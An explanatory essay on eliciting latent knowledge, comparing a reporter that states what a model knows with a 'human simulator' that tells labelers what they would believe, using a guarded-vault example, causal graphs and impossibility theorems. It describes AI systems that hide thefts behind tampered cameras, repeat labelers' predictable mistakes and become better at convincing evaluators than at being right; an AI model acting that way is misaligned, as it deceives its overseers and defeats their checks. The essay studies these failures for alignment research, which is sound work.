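# Distinguishing Truthful Answers from Answers That Track What Human Labelers Believe

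## Two policies that give the same answers in training

Developers commonly train an AI system to answer questions by collecting answers that a labeler (a person or process) has judged, then adjusting the system until its answers match those judgments. The system can match them perfectly by reporting what is true or by predicting what the labeler would believe. Both policies produce the same answers wherever the labeler is right, so developers cannot use a training score that only counts matches to tell which one the system has learned. The two policies give different answers later, on questions the labeler would get wrong.

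Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. A latent fact is one that the questioner cannot observe directly. The name and most of the vocabulary come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a fact can be latent for the labeler but not for the model, either because the model has an observation that the labeler lacks or because the model is better at interpreting data they both have. As an example of the second case, they describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot make out the shape of the object ahead.

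### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues build their report around the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. Its owner does not know how to operate them all, so an AI system controls them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system runs many candidate sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

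But people rate the predicted footage, which can be misleading. A strong enough search may find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that makes the camera show a quiet room whatever happens in it. People would then rate the footage highly, and the system would carry out the plan. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and partly because the owner would be paying for sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

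Their alternative is to ask the predictor questions. A model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since the tampering determines what the footage looks like. So they add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter truthfully answers "no", people can reject the plan even if nobody understands how the tampering would have worked.

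Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for a predictor to "know" that the diamond is gone, but they list signs that together make a strong case that it does. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and the model achieves a low loss (the penalty that training reduces) because of that correlation. They also consider only clear-cut cases, such as a thief taking the diamond and leaving a replica. They exclude the case of a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about the right answer.

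### The direct translator and the human simulator

People can only supply reliable training data for the reporter about situations they understand. The first strategy in the 2021 report is therefore to let a weak AI run the vault, so that a person watching the film can follow everything that happens, including clumsy tampering. The developers train the reporter on those cases and hope that it still answers correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

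To see what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues assume a very simple predictor. It uses a Bayes net, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor takes the earlier footage and the actions as given and computes the probabilities of the other variables. The labeler also has a Bayes net, but with different variables.

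The *direct translator* is the reporter that the developers want. It converts the predictor's variables into the labeler's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the labeler has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the labeler's variable to match. It therefore reports what the predictor represents as true.

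The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that as its answer. If the footage shows a diamond, the simulator answers that there is a diamond, whatever the rest of the predictor's state contains.

Other authors use different names for the translator and the simulator. The 2021 post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls the translator the "intended policy" and the simulator the "instrumental policy", because the simulator answers well only as a means to a low loss. Friedl and colleagues call the simulator an "evaluation simulator", because the judge need not be human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes telling a language model during training how reliable its current overseer is, uses both original terms.

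Training could plausibly produce either policy. The predictor already models what is happening, so the easiest thing for the reporter to learn may be to translate that information into words. According to the same 2021 post, a large share of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this. But a model whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict labelers, whereas it may have to learn to translate from scratch.

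Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training will find the simulator. Their method is a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes a possible world where it fails. A single coherent failure means the first player must try again. Because a strategy should work regardless of how the predictor works internally, it should also work for a simple predictor, so the Bayes net's lack of realism is a less serious weakness than it appears. A successful counterexample does not establish how likely the failure is. The vault example shows that the simulator is possible and that the score does not exclude it, but not that the simulator is likely.

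### A running example with seven variables

A stripped-down vault makes the comparison exact. It has these variables:

- **W**, the state of the world: the diamond is present or gone.
- **T**, tampering: someone has tampered with the camera, or nobody has.
- **C**, the camera image: a diamond or an empty pedestal.
- **B**, the labeler's belief about the diamond.
- **L**, the label that the labeler writes down.
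- **S**, the predictor's internal state.
- **A**, the reporter's answer.

The camera shows a diamond if the diamond is present or if someone has tampered; otherwise it shows an empty pedestal. The labeler believes the image and writes down that belief. The predictor is accurate, so S contains the correct values of W, T and C. This assumption makes a truthful answer, which matches the world, the same as an honest one, which matches what the system assigns the highest probability. The translator reads W from S and reports it. The simulator reads C from S, works out what the labeler would believe, and reports that belief.

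| Case | W | T | C | B and L | Translator's A | Simulator's A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | present | no | diamond | present | present | present |
| Open theft | gone | no | empty | gone | gone | gone |
| Hidden theft | gone | yes | diamond | present | gone | present |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 cases, all of them quiet days or open thefts. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels. If the next 1,000 cases include 50 hidden thefts, the translator answers every case correctly, while the simulator gets those 50 wrong. The simulator is still 95 percent accurate, but its errors fall on exactly the cases for which the owner wanted a reporter. More labels from the same labeler would not expose these errors, because the simulator would match all 1,000 new labels and the translator only 950.

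Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to classify code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training set is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal policies on that set. They give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch.

### When the labels contain mistakes

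The two reporters tie only if the training labels are correct. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training cases were hidden thefts and the labeler, trusting the film, marked all 20 "present". The translator would then match 980 labels while the simulator would still match all 1,000, so training would favor the simulator.

This happens only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If a tired labeler had pressed the wrong key at random in 20 ordinary cases, neither reporter could have predicted those errors, and both would have matched 980 labels. A simulator can copy only systematic errors, and Christiano and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, any amount of systematic error gives the simulator the lower loss.

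They nevertheless treat bad labels as the lesser problem and suggest several remedies. Developers could penalise an answer only when the labeler is confident that some alternative is unambiguously better, train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong, or search for the few examples that disproportionately affect what the reporter learns and relabel them more carefully. If some other feature of training favoured the translator, training could also tolerate some labeling errors. In the example, that advantage would only have to outweigh 20 mismatches. It is reasonable to hope that these measures would handle ordinary carelessness, but they seem less likely to work for the hidden theft, where the labeler is confident, the film is flawless, and a critic would have to raise a doubt that nothing on the screen supports.

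### A stronger simulator

Developers could also have someone who knows the truth write the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the cases. In their example, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer reviewing the footage thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is sound.

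Suppose that, in the running example, the operator stages 20 hidden thefts among the 1,000 training cases and labels those cases "gone". The translator matches all 1,000 labels and the simulator only 980, so the translator now fits the data better.

A better simulator does as well as the translator in training. It does the best inference it can within the human picture of the world, instead of copying the conclusion of an observer who thinks of three weaknesses. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds that the actions exploit number 9, and answers "gone". Like the translator, it matches 1,000 training answers. It would make a mistake in training only where the predictor had missed the operator's trick, and the translator would make a mistake there too.

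The simulator cannot handle an attack that no human concept covers. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as an example, a fact about transistors that leads to corrupted memory under conditions that look harmless to any person. The predictor represents the attack and the translator reports the theft, but the simulator, even with careful inference using human concepts, detects nothing wrong and answers "present".

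Teaching the labelers more, perhaps with AI assistance, moves this boundary outwards, but the simulator can then reason with the enlarged set of concepts. The labelers may also never catch up. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to fit data, and people might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge by steps they can follow. (If the predictor's concepts do not line up with human ones at all, the right answer itself becomes hard to define.)

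### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Many proposals for telling the two reporters apart use the language of causation. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the vault, W and T point to C, C points to B, and B points to L. On the machine's side, W, T and C point to S, and S points to A. The arrows into S are a simplification, because the predictor learns about W and T from the actions and the footage.

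No arrow runs from W to L, so the diamond affects the label only through the image. Friedl and colleagues make the same point with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with added nodes for the system's decision and for the score that training rewards. If the developers cannot observe a variable, they cannot draw an arrow from it to the score.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and lets the effects follow. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one that originates outside the system under study, so it need not be a human action. In the training data the image and the diamond always agree, so someone who observes an empty pedestal can infer that the diamond is gone. Someone who intervenes by feeding a photograph of an empty pedestal into the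 camera line learns nothing about the diamond. W stays "present" while C, B and L all change, so the translator still answers "present" but the simulator switches to "gone".

Friedl and colleagues use "intervention" more broadly, for any change in how a variable gets its value, including a change in its probabilities. Nobody tampers during training, but thieves fake the image in 5 percent of cases in the later period, so the move from one to the other is an intervention on W and T in their sense.

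A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in a particular past case if one variable had been different and the other circumstances had stayed the same. Answering it requires the rule by which each variable follows from its causes, as well as the arrows in a causal diagram. This is why Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this account, called it structural, after the structural equation models of mid-century econometrics.

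If there had been no tampering in a hidden theft that the labeler marked "present", W would still be "gone", T would be "no", and the rules would give an empty pedestal and the label "gone". This would change the simulator's answer but not the translator's. If the diamond had instead stayed in place behind the faked image, the image and the label would have been the same, and only the translator's answer would have changed. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for proposed solutions, illustrates the two reporters with this second pair of worlds. The simulator answers "yes" in both, while the translator answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

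### What another criterion would have to do

To improve on the training score, a criterion must accept the translator, reject the simulator, and be usable by people who do not know W. It is easy to meet some of these requirements but not all. Checking the answers against W in the 50 hidden thefts would accept the translator and reject the simulator, but anyone who could run that check would already know about the thefts. Checking the answers against the labels does not require that knowledge, but the simulator would pass. Rejecting every reporter that matches all 1,000 labels would exclude the simulator, but also the translator.

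In causal terms, when W changes and C does not, the translator's answer changes but the simulator's stays the same. Testing for this requires pairs of cases with the same image but different underlying facts, and the tester must know the facts in each case. Staged thefts provide such pairs, which would expose the plain simulator. The stronger simulator still passes, because human concepts cover any trick that people can deliberately stage.

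That is the main reason why so many proposals examine how the reporter produces its answers, not just the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues think that information beyond behaviour is probably necessary, and Friedl and colleagues prove impossibility theorems that support this view. Looking inside the reporter is also difficult, though. In the running example, S has an entry marked W, so it is easy to see which reporter reads it, but a trained network has no such marks. A researcher who searches its activations for the one that stands for "the diamond is present" may instead find one that stands for "a person would think the diamond is present", and the two will agree on every case that the researcher can check.

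## What correct feedback can and cannot guarantee

Because a network's internal state is hard to read, developers might hope to get honest answers from good feedback alone. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so developers who reward truth also reward honesty. But they also prove that the system may still end up a simulator, even if the labeler makes no mistakes during training. Both results depend on restrictive conditions, and the proofs have gaps, though most are easy to fill.

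### Diagrams, agents and training strategies

A causal influence diagram has a decision node (here, the system's answer), a utility node (its score), and *chance nodes* for ordinary variables such as the diamond. Arrows into the decision node come from whatever the system observes before it answers. The diagram gives a rule, possibly random, for every node except the decision. The system supplies that rule, its *policy*, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible observation. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

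A policy describes how a system behaves in only one setting. Friedl and colleagues therefore define an *agent* as a map from distributions to policies, which gives the policy the system would follow after any change to how the variables get their values. The agent is *robustly capable* if the policy is optimal for every such change.

Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. The system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". Developers check its answers against a different station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the gauge's reading and rely on its prior expectation of wind, or on inferences from the other measurements. The theorems assume an agent that is optimal after every possible change of this kind, which is a very demanding standard.

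A *training strategy* consists of a score that developers can calculate from what they observe, a procedure for collecting data under the distributions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers questions honestly, including those about facts that are latent for the developers.

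### Honest mistakes

Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. Whether it is honest depends on the agent's own model of the world, which may contain wrong arrows or wrong probabilities. Write P for the true probabilities, Q for the agent's, and o for what the agent observes. The answer y is honest if

Q(Y = y | o) ≥ Q(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

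In other words, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues point out that the question could also be a request for a probability, an expected value, or something the agent outright believes, and each reading would need its own definition. They also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world, which sets aside ontology mismatch, and that the agent is never mistaken about o itself.

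They use a football referee to show that someone can be honest without being truthful. The referee cannot see whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he thinks someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules the goal offside. He is honest too, since the ruling is his best guess.

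The first referee has an accurate model but not enough information. The second has all the information he needs but a bad model.

### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 assumes that neither problem arises. Friedl and colleagues say that an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly if every observation it might make singles out one most likely value, and that value is wrong with probability zero. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the observation determines Y with probability 1. If it holds, the agent's best guess about Y is always right above some level of capability, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

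Applying the theorem requires some reason to think that a capable agent has an accurate model. Richens and Everitt (2024) provide one in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for instance by fixing its value or switching "yes" to "no". Their agent knows which intervention has taken place. They prove that the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of such interventions are enough to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that affects its score.

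The vault example shows how behaviour can reveal a model. Suppose someone tampers with the camera in 20 percent of cases, and the system earns a point for matching the label. Suppose also that we hide all the system's observations, which Richens and Everitt count as a permitted change, and tell it that an outsider puts the diamond in place with probability m and removes it otherwise. The labeler will write "present" if the diamond is there, or if it is gone and someone has tampered with the camera, so the probability of that label is m + 0.2(1 − m). As m increases, an optimal system switches its answer from "gone" to "present" when this probability reaches one half, at m = 0.375. Anyone who finds that switching point can calculate the 20 percent from it without asking the system about tampering. Richens and Everitt's algorithm queries the agent with different mixtures, finds the ones at which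 the best decision changes, and calculates the diagram from them.

Real agents are not optimal. Richens and Everitt measure the shortfall by *regret*, δ, which is the expected score an agent loses compared with an optimal policy. For small δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows at most in proportion to δ. Friedl and colleagues use this to bound the error in Q(Y | o). If Y is guessable, its true value has probability 1 given o, so the agent must give that value a probability of at least 1 − kδ for some constant k. When kδ is below one half, the agent gives the true value the highest probability, so its best guess is right.

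The result has limits that matter for ELK. Richens and Everitt require good performance after local interventions on every variable in the environment, and they require that the agent's decision not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. The second requirement fits a reporter answering questions about recorded footage, but not one whose answers lead the owner to reject a plan and so change what happens to the diamond. Friedl and colleagues note that later work partly extends the theorem to such cases. The reconstruction also covers only variables that affect the score, whereas Friedl and colleagues restate it for all chance nodes. W meets the original condition because it affects the label through the image, but a fact that never influenced any label would not.

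Another difficulty is that Theorem 4.1 holds only for "almost all" diagrams, meaning that probabilities drawn at random would have no chance of producing an exception. Richens and Everitt need this clause because, in a few finely balanced environments, a variable affects the score without ever changing which decision is best. But random draws would also have no chance of producing a Y that the observations determine with certainty, unless the agent observes Y directly. The theorem could therefore be true as stated even if every environment in which the observations determine an unobserved Y is an exception. The flaw is probably in the theorem's statement rather than the idea, because an accurate model leads to a correct best guess in any environment. If the observations always make some value of Y at least 99 percent certain, an agent with an accurate model will give honest answers that are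 true at least 99 percent of the time.

Rewarding true answers favors honesty even when the agent is unsure of Y. Suppose an agent thinks it 70 percent likely that the diamond is present, and earns a point for a true answer. It expects 0.7 points for "present" and 0.3 for "gone", so the honest answer has the higher expected reward. If the labeler flips one verdict in ten at random, the expected rewards become 0.66 and 0.34, which still favor the honest answer. Feedback therefore gives the right incentive on the cases it covers if any mistakes are random, but developers also want honest answers on the cases it does not cover.

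### Two goals that fit the same training

Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as given. In the switching example, a system that earned points for matching W instead of the label would change its answer at m = 0.5, however common tampering was. An observer must therefore know the system's goal to infer anything about its model from the switching point. If nobody ever tampers, both systems switch at 0.5, and an observer can't infer either system's goal from its behaviour.

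Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The functions *substantially diverge* if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second function is very bad according to the first.

An agent that learns the wrong one of two such goals may still act competently when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In Friedl and colleagues' definition, the agent is optimal for the training goal on the training distributions, but on new distributions it is optimal for some other goal and very suboptimal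 for the training goal. Being optimal for another goal distinguishes it from an agent that merely gets confused in unfamiliar surroundings.

Friedl and colleagues don't formally define how bad "very suboptimal" is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out the same gap in a 2022 definition of goal misgeneralisation, which required low reward without formally saying what counts as low. The gap makes little difference for the vault, because the definition of divergence requires only one distribution on which the policy does badly, and the simulator scores zero if every case is a hidden theft. In the later period, with 50 hidden thefts per 1,000 cases, the simulator still scores 95 percent, which one could hardly call very suboptimal.

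Lemma 1 combines these definitions. If a training strategy may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, then the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that pursues the divergent goal optimally everywhere. Because the two goals have the same optimal policies in training, this agent is also optimal for the training goal there, so the strategy may output it.

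### Labelers who make predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the labeler is sometimes wrong during training. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the labeler's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. They state that when such mistakes occur, every robustly capable agent is a simulator and dishonest.

An agent that earns a point for matching the labeler's verdict does best by giving the verdict the labeler is most likely to give, so an optimal agent repeats the labeler's predictable mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an experiment with a similar outcome, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at producing right answers.

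To show that the agent is also dishonest, the proof must show that it knows better. For this step, it uses the detailed version of Theorem 4.1, which assumes that Y is guessable. Theorem 5.1 does not assume this, and learnable mistakes do not imply that Y is guessable.

Suppose the reporter sees only the image and a floor sensor, not W. When the image shows a diamond and the sensor has tripped, the diamond is gone in 80 percent of cases. The labeler looks only at the image and writes "present". The most probable label, "present", differs from the most probable truth, "gone", so the mistake is learnable. But the diamond is still there in the other 20 percent of cases, so W is not guessable, and the cited theorem does not apply.

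The proof does not need guessability. If the agent's probability for "gone" is within 30 percentage points of the true 80 percent, it still exceeds one half, and "present" is not the agent's best guess. Richens and Everitt's bound on the model's errors implies this accuracy for a sufficiently capable agent. The theorem therefore needs a single most probable truth, which need not be certain. This version also avoids the problem with "almost all" diagrams, because environments where the truth is only probable are not rare.

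A second gap is harder to fill. Friedl and colleagues' appendix restates the theorem for agents that are optimal on *some* training distribution, while Richens and Everitt's result requires near-optimal behaviour after every local intervention. Consider an agent that believes the camera never lies and the floor sensor trips at random. It answers "present", matches every label in training, and is perfectly honest, since "present" is what it believes. It is in the position of the referee who suspected a bribe. So the theorem is plausible for agents that remain capable under every shift, but false for agents that are only known to do well in training. (The owner gets the same wrong answer from either.)

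### Faultless labels

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, shows that a training strategy may output the simulator instead of an honest agent. It assumes that the score is the labeler's verdict, that the labeler makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution, and that the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

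The vault is simple enough for a full proof. Let the diamond be sometimes present and sometimes gone during training, with nobody tampering. The two utility functions are:

- **U_truth** = 1 if A = W, and 0 otherwise.
- **U_label** = 1 if A = L, and 0 otherwise.

The argument then takes five steps.

1. Without tampering, the image matches the diamond and the label matches the image, so L = W in every training case.
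2. U_truth and U_label therefore give every answer the same score in training. They have the same optimal policies, and the environment is ambiguous between them.
3. Now take a distribution in which thieves remove every diamond and fake every image. W is always "gone" and L is always "present". Every optimal policy for U_label answers "present" and scores 0 on U_truth.
4. Consider the agent that gives the most probable label under every distribution. By step 2, it is optimal for both functions on the training distributions. By step 3, it is wrong about every hidden theft.
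5. The strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, so it may output this one.

The translator is also optimal in training, so by the same reasoning the strategy may output it. The theorem gives no reason to expect either agent over the other.

Friedl and colleagues derive the result from Lemma 1 by taking U_truth as the training goal, which makes the simulator a case of goal misgeneralisation. This fits poorly with the theorem's premise that the developers cannot calculate U_truth on cases where W is latent and instead use the labeler's verdict, U_label, as the score. Judged by U_label, the simulator generalises perfectly and the translator departs from the training goal. The conclusion is still correct, since step 4 shows directly that the simulator is optimal. But the simulator follows the function it was trained on and departs only from the developers' intention,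 so the problem could equally be described as a badly specified goal whose flaw does not show up in training.

### How far the impossibility reaches

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a narrower result than its title suggests. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The theorem is narrower still, since it covers only strategies that are indifferent between capable agents. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either one. Given that premise, the conclusion follows once the simulator is shown to be optimal in training, which is the proof's main contribution.

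A training strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent between equally good policies. An ordinary training run scores only answers, but the network's architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser all influence which of several equally good policies it reaches. If these influences produced the translator in 999 runs out of 1,000, Theorem 5.2 would still apply because the simulator would remain possible, but developers would have good reason to be pleased. If they knew that their algorithm never produced the simulator, the theorem would not apply. A preference for simple or fast policies might supply such a bias, if it happened to favour the translator. Friedl and colleagues' example of a strategy that is not indifferent is to keep training until the agent reaches some level of capability, but raising that level would not supply the bias, because both the translator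 and the simulator can reach it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* depends on this kind of favorable generalization. It trains a model with overseers of varying reliability, then prompts it at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal overseer. If no ideal overseer appears in training, the data are consistent with both telling the truth and satisfying the best overseer seen so far. The proposal cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with scale. This makes it more plausible that a model has the knowledge the method tries to draw out. It does not guarantee that the model will use that knowledge as intended, and Theorem 5.2 rules out only such a guarantee.

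The theorem also does not cover training that uses a model's internal state. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policies it follows, so two networks that always give the same answers count as the same agent, however differently they compute them. Each row of training data contains an intervention, a policy, the observable variables and the score, but no activations. They suggest feedback based on activations as future work, without claiming that it would succeed. They do say that their results cover systems that are not agents in the everyday sense, such as Scientist AI, a proposed predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) says that this predictor treats the truth of a claim as a latent variable.

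The theorem still applies if staged hidden thefts with correct labels are added to the training set, as long as the labeler who knows about the staged tricks would make mistakes somewhere else. The stronger simulator then replaces the simple one. The theorem would stop applying only if the training distributions included every distribution on which the labeler errs, with correct verdicts for all of them.

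### Why scoring rules do not solve the problem

Statisticians and economists have long known how to reward honest forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its actual probabilities. Suppose a reporter thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the diamond is gone, and announces a probability r. Its penalty is (1 − r)² if the diamond is gone and r² if it is not. The expected penalty is 0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r², which is smallest at r = 0.8, so announcing a higher or lower probability increases the expected penalty.

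Friedl and colleagues give several reasons why such rules do not solve ELK. One is that the rules require agents to report a whole probability distribution, whereas the agents in their framework assert a single value, as language models usually do in conversation. They add that no scoring rule can elicit the mode, or most probable value, and cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich. But that proof concerns continuous quantities, where a peak may be too narrow for any sample to reveal. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler extend it to continuous distributions with a single peak. They also mention that the mode of a discrete variable does have a suitable rule, the zero-one loss, which penalises every wrong answer equally. Friedl and colleagues' variables are discrete, so the objection about the mode fails. Their own reward of one point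 for a true answer is the zero-one loss expressed as a reward.

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what actually happened, but in a hidden theft the vault's owner does not know what happened. If the owner scores the forecast against the label instead, the penalty is always r², because the labeler always writes "present". The reporter therefore does best by announcing r = 0. The rule still works as designed, but it now elicits an honest forecast of the label rather than of what happened.

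Scoring rules and similar mechanisms also work only while the reward is at stake. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but this holds only if the auctioneer actually hands over the object. The developers of a question-answering system want honest answers after training has ended, when nobody is scoring them, so they need training to shape the system's goal as well as reward honesty in the moment. A different scoring rule would not help, because on training cases where the label is always right, a system that reports its probability for W and a system that reports its probability for L give the same numbers and get the same score under every rule.

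## Causal definitions applied to the training process

When the labels are faultless, no score on the answers separates the direct translator from the human simulator, so developers might instead impose a condition on how the reporter produces its answers. The obvious condition is that an answer must not depend on what the labeler believes, since such dependence seems to be the human simulator's flaw. However, causal theory offers several meanings of "depend". The condition also rejects the direct translator under some of them, accepts the human simulator under others, and under one, the training data cannot determine whether a reporter meets it.

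Christiano considers a causal approach in *paulfchristiano s shortform*, a page of short notes on work in progress. In his example, "there is a dog" causes "there is a barking sound". Suppose a network answers "Is there a dog?" by checking whether a labeler would think so. Its answers will not fit that causal structure, because a labeler's mistake about the dog does not affect the barking. He applies typical definitions of causality to machine-learning training and concludes that a definition based on interventions helps if and only if some of the interventions leave the labeler mistaken.

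The note has only a few lines on this. The verdicts on the other definitions are deductions from the vault's graph, not published results.

### The training run as part of the graph

The vault's graph describes a single case, so it needs extending to cover training. Let R be the trained reporter, the rule that turns the predictor's state S into an answer A. Each of the 1,000 training cases has its own W, T, C, B, L and S. Arrows run from all the training states and labels into R, and from R into every later answer. The case the owner later asks about has its own world, image and state, and perhaps a labeler with a belief about it.

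"The labeler's beliefs" could therefore mean either the beliefs that labelers held during training or the belief that someone holds about the later case. Only the beliefs held during training can affect the later answer, through the labels and R.

### But-for dependence

One event is a *but-for* cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that during training the labelers had believed the diamond was gone whenever the image showed it and present whenever the pedestal looked empty. They would have written 1,000 reversed labels, and a run that would otherwise have produced the translator would have produced a reporter that reads W and gives the opposite word. In a hidden theft, that reporter would have answered "present" instead of "gone".

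So the translator's and simulator's answers both depend on the labelers' beliefs for the same reason, and the condition rejects both. It would reject any reporter that learned from the labels, but accept one that outputs "present" whatever the labels are.

Developers could narrow the condition to one belief at a time. If one labeler had been wrong about one quiet day, the other 999 labels would probably have led training to the same reporter. No single belief would then be a but-for cause of the later answer, so the condition would accept both reporters. Whichever version developers choose, the condition measures how heavily training relies on the labels, which is the same for both reporters.

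The translator needs the labels to learn which word goes with which state of the vault, but not to learn where the diamond is. Reversing all the labelers' beliefs at once changes the meaning of the words along with the alleged facts, so a but-for test cannot distinguish harmless dependence on the labels for word meanings from dependence on them for facts.

### Actual causation

But-for tests also give odd results when an outcome has more support than it needs. If a motion passes by eleven votes to none, no single vote was necessary, yet the votes plainly caused the result. Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* for such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

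1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that freezing them at their actual values and changing X would change the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X would do.

Suppose that training chooses between a rule and its reverse by counting which one matches more labels, and keeps the original rule in a tie. Changing 500 of the 1,000 beliefs leaves the reporter unchanged, but changing 501 reverses it. Any 501 beliefs together are then a cause of the later answer, so every belief is part of some cause. This is again true of both reporters.

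Requiring that the diamond's true state be an actual cause of the answer is more promising than forbidding a bad cause. This requirement correctly distinguishes the translator from the simulator when a faked image hides a theft. Putting the diamond back while leaving the faked image in place would change the translator's answer, but the simulator's would stay the same no matter which other variables were held fixed.

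But in an open theft both reporters pass, because putting the diamond back changes the image, which changes the simulator's answer. On a quiet day, removing the diamond has the same effect. W is therefore an actual cause of both reporters' answers on every kind of case in the faultless training set. The developers could tell the reporters apart on these cases only by freezing the image while changing the diamond. Halpern's definition doesn't require this, because it is satisfied if any choice of frozen variables works, including freezing none.

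### The belief about the case at hand

Perhaps the condition should ignore training and concern only the belief of someone looking at the later case. The simulator easily meets this condition, because it predicts the belief from the image without consulting anyone. If a guard phones the labeler during a hidden theft and tells them the truth, B switches from "present" to "gone", but the simulator still answers "present". It gives the same answer if nobody is watching the film.

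The answer and the belief agree because the image causes both, not because one causes the other. A condition on B would detect a different fault, such as a chatbot that reads the user's opinion in the question and repeats it.

The developers' real aim is to forbid dependence on a *prediction* of B, which the simulator computes somewhere between S and A. That prediction is inside the reporter and is not a variable in the training process. To test for this dependence, the developers would have to intervene on the model's internal state by finding the prediction in the network and changing it.

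### Path-specific effects

Pearl's definition of a *path-specific effect* gives a principled way to freeze the image. To measure this effect, one changes a variable from a reference value to a new one, but lets only chosen arrows carry the change. Along every other arrow, the variable acts as though it still had the reference value. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses this definition to design training objectives.

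Suppose we change W from "present" to "gone" on a quiet day and let only the arrow from W to S carry the change. The image stays the same, so the translator's answer changes to "gone" while the simulator's does not change. This effect is exactly the difference between the two reporters, and no other definition considered so far captures it on an ordinary case. The effect is hard to measure because a state in which the diamond is gone and the image shows a diamond is a hidden theft, so the developers need a hidden theft in which they know W.

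The same idea does not work as a prohibition that blocks influence through the labelers' beliefs during training. Each training case influences R both through the state that the reporter reads and through the image, the belief and the label. Blocking the route through belief means replacing the belief B with a reference value, say "present", in all 1,000 cases. Every label is then "present", so the reporter learns to always say "present".

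Discarding the labels altogether is no better, because it still doesn't separate the translator, which reports W, from the simulator, which reports the image. The real labels exclude two other rules, reporting the opposite of W and reporting the opposite of the image, but leave the translator and the simulator tied. Without labels, all four rules tie, because blocking the route through belief removes the only signal that links a state to an answer.

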